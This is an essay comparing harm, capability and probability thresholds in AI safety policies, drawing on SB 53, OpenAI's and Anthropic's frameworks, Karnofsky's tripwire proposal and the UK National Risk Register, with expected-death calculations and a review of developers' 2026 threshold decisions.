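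Every definition with numbers can be met by either casualties or economic damage. The laws' thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion imply $20 million per casualty, and OpenAI's thresholds of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars imply roughly $100 million. Glennerster and colleagues valued a life at $1.3 million and Righetti used $8.75 million, so these definitions require economic damage to be much worse than the equivalent loss of life. NotPetya, usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, would exceed the laws' dollar threshold but not OpenAI's.

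The choice of size also determines how much evidence there could be about frequency. On Clauset and Woodard's curve for terrorist attacks, attacks that kill at least 50 people are about 270 times as common as attacks as deadly as the one in New York, and they happened two or three times a year in the four decades studied. Nearly all involved ordinary weapons, so they provide little evidence about AI, but they are real attacks of the size that SB 53 covers. Only the attacks of September 2001 reached OpenAI's "thousands" by deaths alone in that period. No known terrorist attack has come near the damage of COVID-19.

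### Harm, capability and probability

A harm threshold, such as the 50 casualties in SB 53, sets how bad an outcome has to be before a rule applies. A capability threshold, such as CB-1, describes what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. A probability threshold limits how likely an outcome may become. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls a threshold that combines probability with harm a risk threshold. Such a threshold might bar an AI model from raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by more than 0.01 percentage points.

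Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because they are set directly in terms of what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so the paper recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It adds that governments have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

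Righetti's model of lone attackers shows how a limit on acceptable risk might be translated into a capability threshold. On his central estimates, an AI model that raises science graduates' success rate in the laboratory by 10 percentage points adds about 0.32 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If a government would accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the capability threshold would be a rise of about 3 percentage points in the graduates' success rate.

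A rise from 6% to 9% would be difficult to detect. A trial would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the trial by Hong and colleagues had only 153 participants in total. The threshold also depends on Righetti's attempt rates. If attempts were a sixth as common as he assumes, the same tolerance for risk would permit a rise of about 19 points instead of 3.

A probability limit also needs a baseline. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 comparison of company policy and government guidance, concluded that Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than maximum yearly probabilities between 0.01% and 0.00000001% would. But Righetti's estimate for lone attackers without any help from AI is 0.15% a year, 15 times the top of that range. A limit on the total risk of such attacks would therefore be exceeded even without AI, so a workable limit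 has to apply to the risk that AI adds.

IAPS also noted that Anthropic sometimes defined acceptable risk relative to the risk of misuse without AI. February's *Risk Report* takes a similar approach to sabotage by AI models. It gives a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large effect, and says this would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself. The arithmetic is right, but a 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points a year to a risk of 0.1% and almost nothing to a risk of one in a billion. A government using a relative limit therefore cannot know how many deaths it is accepting unless somebody also estimates the baseline.

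Companies also have to decide whether to count help that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its own systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if the whole industry had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offered equally helpful models without safeguards, each could truthfully say that removing its own model would change little, even though together they had created all of the risk. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not change when competitors release better models.

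### Karnofsky's tripwires

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who joined Anthropic the following year, made an influential proposal for capability thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Companies would promise in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay release or development if they do not. His later essay, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, listed capabilities that might trigger such promises, including the ability to guide a person without expertise through making a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

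The proposal uses pandemic damage to indicate how much is at stake. A weapon that could do as much damage as a pandemic is worth guarding against even if few people would use it, so help with such a weapon is a sensible tripwire. That is a good reason to list biological weapons ahead of burglary, but it relies only on the size of past pandemics. The number of novices who would try to use such a weapon could vary by a factor of a hundred or more without changing the tripwire.

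Karnofsky presented his list as a sketch. One attraction of the approach is that companies can adopt it before people agree on the size of the risk. People who put the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic at 1% and at 0.01% can both accept that a model should have safeguards before it is able to coach novices in making weapons, though they would disagree about how much the safeguards should cost.

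### The same size, a thousand times less likely

Consider two risks, each of an epidemic that would kill 20 million people, with yearly chances of 0.1% and 0.0001%:

0.1% × 20 million = 20,000 expected annual deaths

0.0001% × 20 million = 20 expected annual deaths

Both epidemics exceed the casualty figures in SB 53 and in OpenAI's policy by the same wide margin, so a threshold based on size alone would treat them alike. At $1.3 million a life, however, the expected loss is $26 billion a year for the more likely epidemic and $26 million for the less likely one. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of an epidemic would reduce the expected annual loss by $13 billion in the first case but only $13 million in the second, so it would be worth its cost only against the more likely epidemic.

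A size threshold can rank risks in the wrong order. An attack that would kill 45 people and has a 50% chance of happening each year causes 22.5 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the less likely epidemic. The attack would fall below SB 53's threshold if nobody else was seriously injured, while the epidemic would be far above it. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a developer can dismiss a remote possibility. But that wording leaves open whether a 0.1% chance a year is material, and lawyers could disagree in good faith about 0.0001%.

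The British government's National Risk Register rates both the impact and the likelihood of each risk on five-level scales, based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The likelihood bands run from under 0.2% to over 25%. In the 2023 edition, a pandemic has the highest impact rating and a likelihood of 5 to 25%, with a scenario of up to 840,000 deaths in the UK. For deliberate attacks, officials judge likelihood from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. This relies on the kind of expert judgement that caused the dispute over the American bioterrorism assessment.

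Such a grid shows a minister that a pandemic deserves more attention than an equally deadly event in the lowest likelihood band, but it is much less useful for comparing risks within that band. The register assesses malicious risks over two years, so an attack with a 0.1% chance each year has a chance of just under 0.2% over that period. It would go in the lowest band, together with an attack a thousand times less likely. The top impact level is also broad, starting at about 1,000 deaths with no upper limit. A government that relied on the grid alone would therefore miss the difference between 20,000 expected deaths a year and 20.

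More bands would help with this only if officials could place a risk in the right one. The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for human-caused epidemics ran from 0.005% to 1%, so forecasters could put the same risk in any of the three lowest bands of the existing grid.

### What developers decided in 2026

Anthropic treated several of its models as having reached CB-1 in 2026, and none as having reached CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is typical. Anthropic applied extra biological safeguards because the model had CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model lacked CB-2 capabilities because it was only modestly different from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limited how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human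 experts.

Mythos 5.2 received the same verdict in November. The blogger thezvi quotes results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* from an exercise in which teams used the model on scientific planning tasks that stand in for weapons work. Graders estimated that reproducing a team's work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new its ideas were.

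The blogger agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but objected that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have put it above. The objection is fair, because the figures of 15 days and 3 out of 10 support different conclusions, and a reader cannot work out how Anthropic weighed them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that, as far as its reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Tests can go out of date quickly when a company releases a new model every few weeks.

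Comparing each model with the last one can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of five releases raised the risk by 20%, every system card could truthfully report a modest change, but the risk after the fifth would be about 2.5 times the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). A fixed limit guards against this, provided the company does not raise it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the higher, Critical threshold in computer security. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might be at this level. The company says it generally takes this kind of cautious approach, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

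These decisions rest on what the models could do, and the companies' summaries describe the remaining risk in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no yearly probability or base rate for either, and the chemical and biological part of the summary for Opus 5.5 gives none, although Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk". OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons and cyberattacks, but its published tiers describe capabilities.

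Verbal ratings are hard to use because "risk" might mean the probability of a catastrophe or its expected harm. Anthropic rated novel weapons as the greater risk although its models were further from being able to help with them. This could be because a novel weapon would kill many more people or because of greater uncertainty, but readers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Anthropic also concluded in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Checking that conclusion would require at least a rough idea of how many expected deaths a "low" rating allows.

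### For and against leaving probabilities out

The best argument for capability thresholds is that developers can check whether a model meets them before anyone is hurt. They can test a model and add safeguards before release, whereas evidence about how often people attempt biological attacks may take decades to accumulate. OpenAI explains that failure on some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but success does not prove that the model has it. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the capability will therefore sometimes add them unnecessarily, which is a small drawback if the safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is a pandemic.

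Leaving out probabilities also removes a source of delay. If a company had to show that the yearly chance of an epidemic exceeded 0.1% before restricting a model, critics could endlessly dispute the attempt rate, the chance of spread and the death toll. A company with a commercial reason to release the model might choose the lowest defensible number for each. Checking whether a model has passed a test is easier than settling these estimates.

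But a capability is only part of the risk. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are far fewer and easier to identify than the general public, so the added danger may have been tiny. Still, the model's capabilities were the same with and without the filters, so comparing them with the CB-1 threshold could not show whether the lapse mattered. An estimate of the probability of harm would have had to account for who the contractors were and how many exchanges took place.

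Extra filters on biological questions use some computing power and annoy some legitimate researchers, but these drawbacks are minor enough that even a small risk justifies the filters. A long delay to a model that might speed up medical research, however, could lead to deaths. Deciding whether to delay release means comparing the expected deaths from misuse with the expected benefits of release, and a capability threshold doesn't measure either one.

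Thresholds that aren't tied to a stated risk are also easy to change. Anthropic's revision of CB-2 in May replaced a test of whether a model could "significantly help" with one of whether it could "functionally substitute" for top experts, Constantin reports. The new wording seems to set a higher bar for what counts as dangerous, so a model could help a team a great deal and still fall below the threshold. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The company may be right that the new wording describes the danger better. If it had published the death toll and the probability that CB-2 was meant to guard against, outsiders could judge whether the revision had raised the risk the company was willing to accept.
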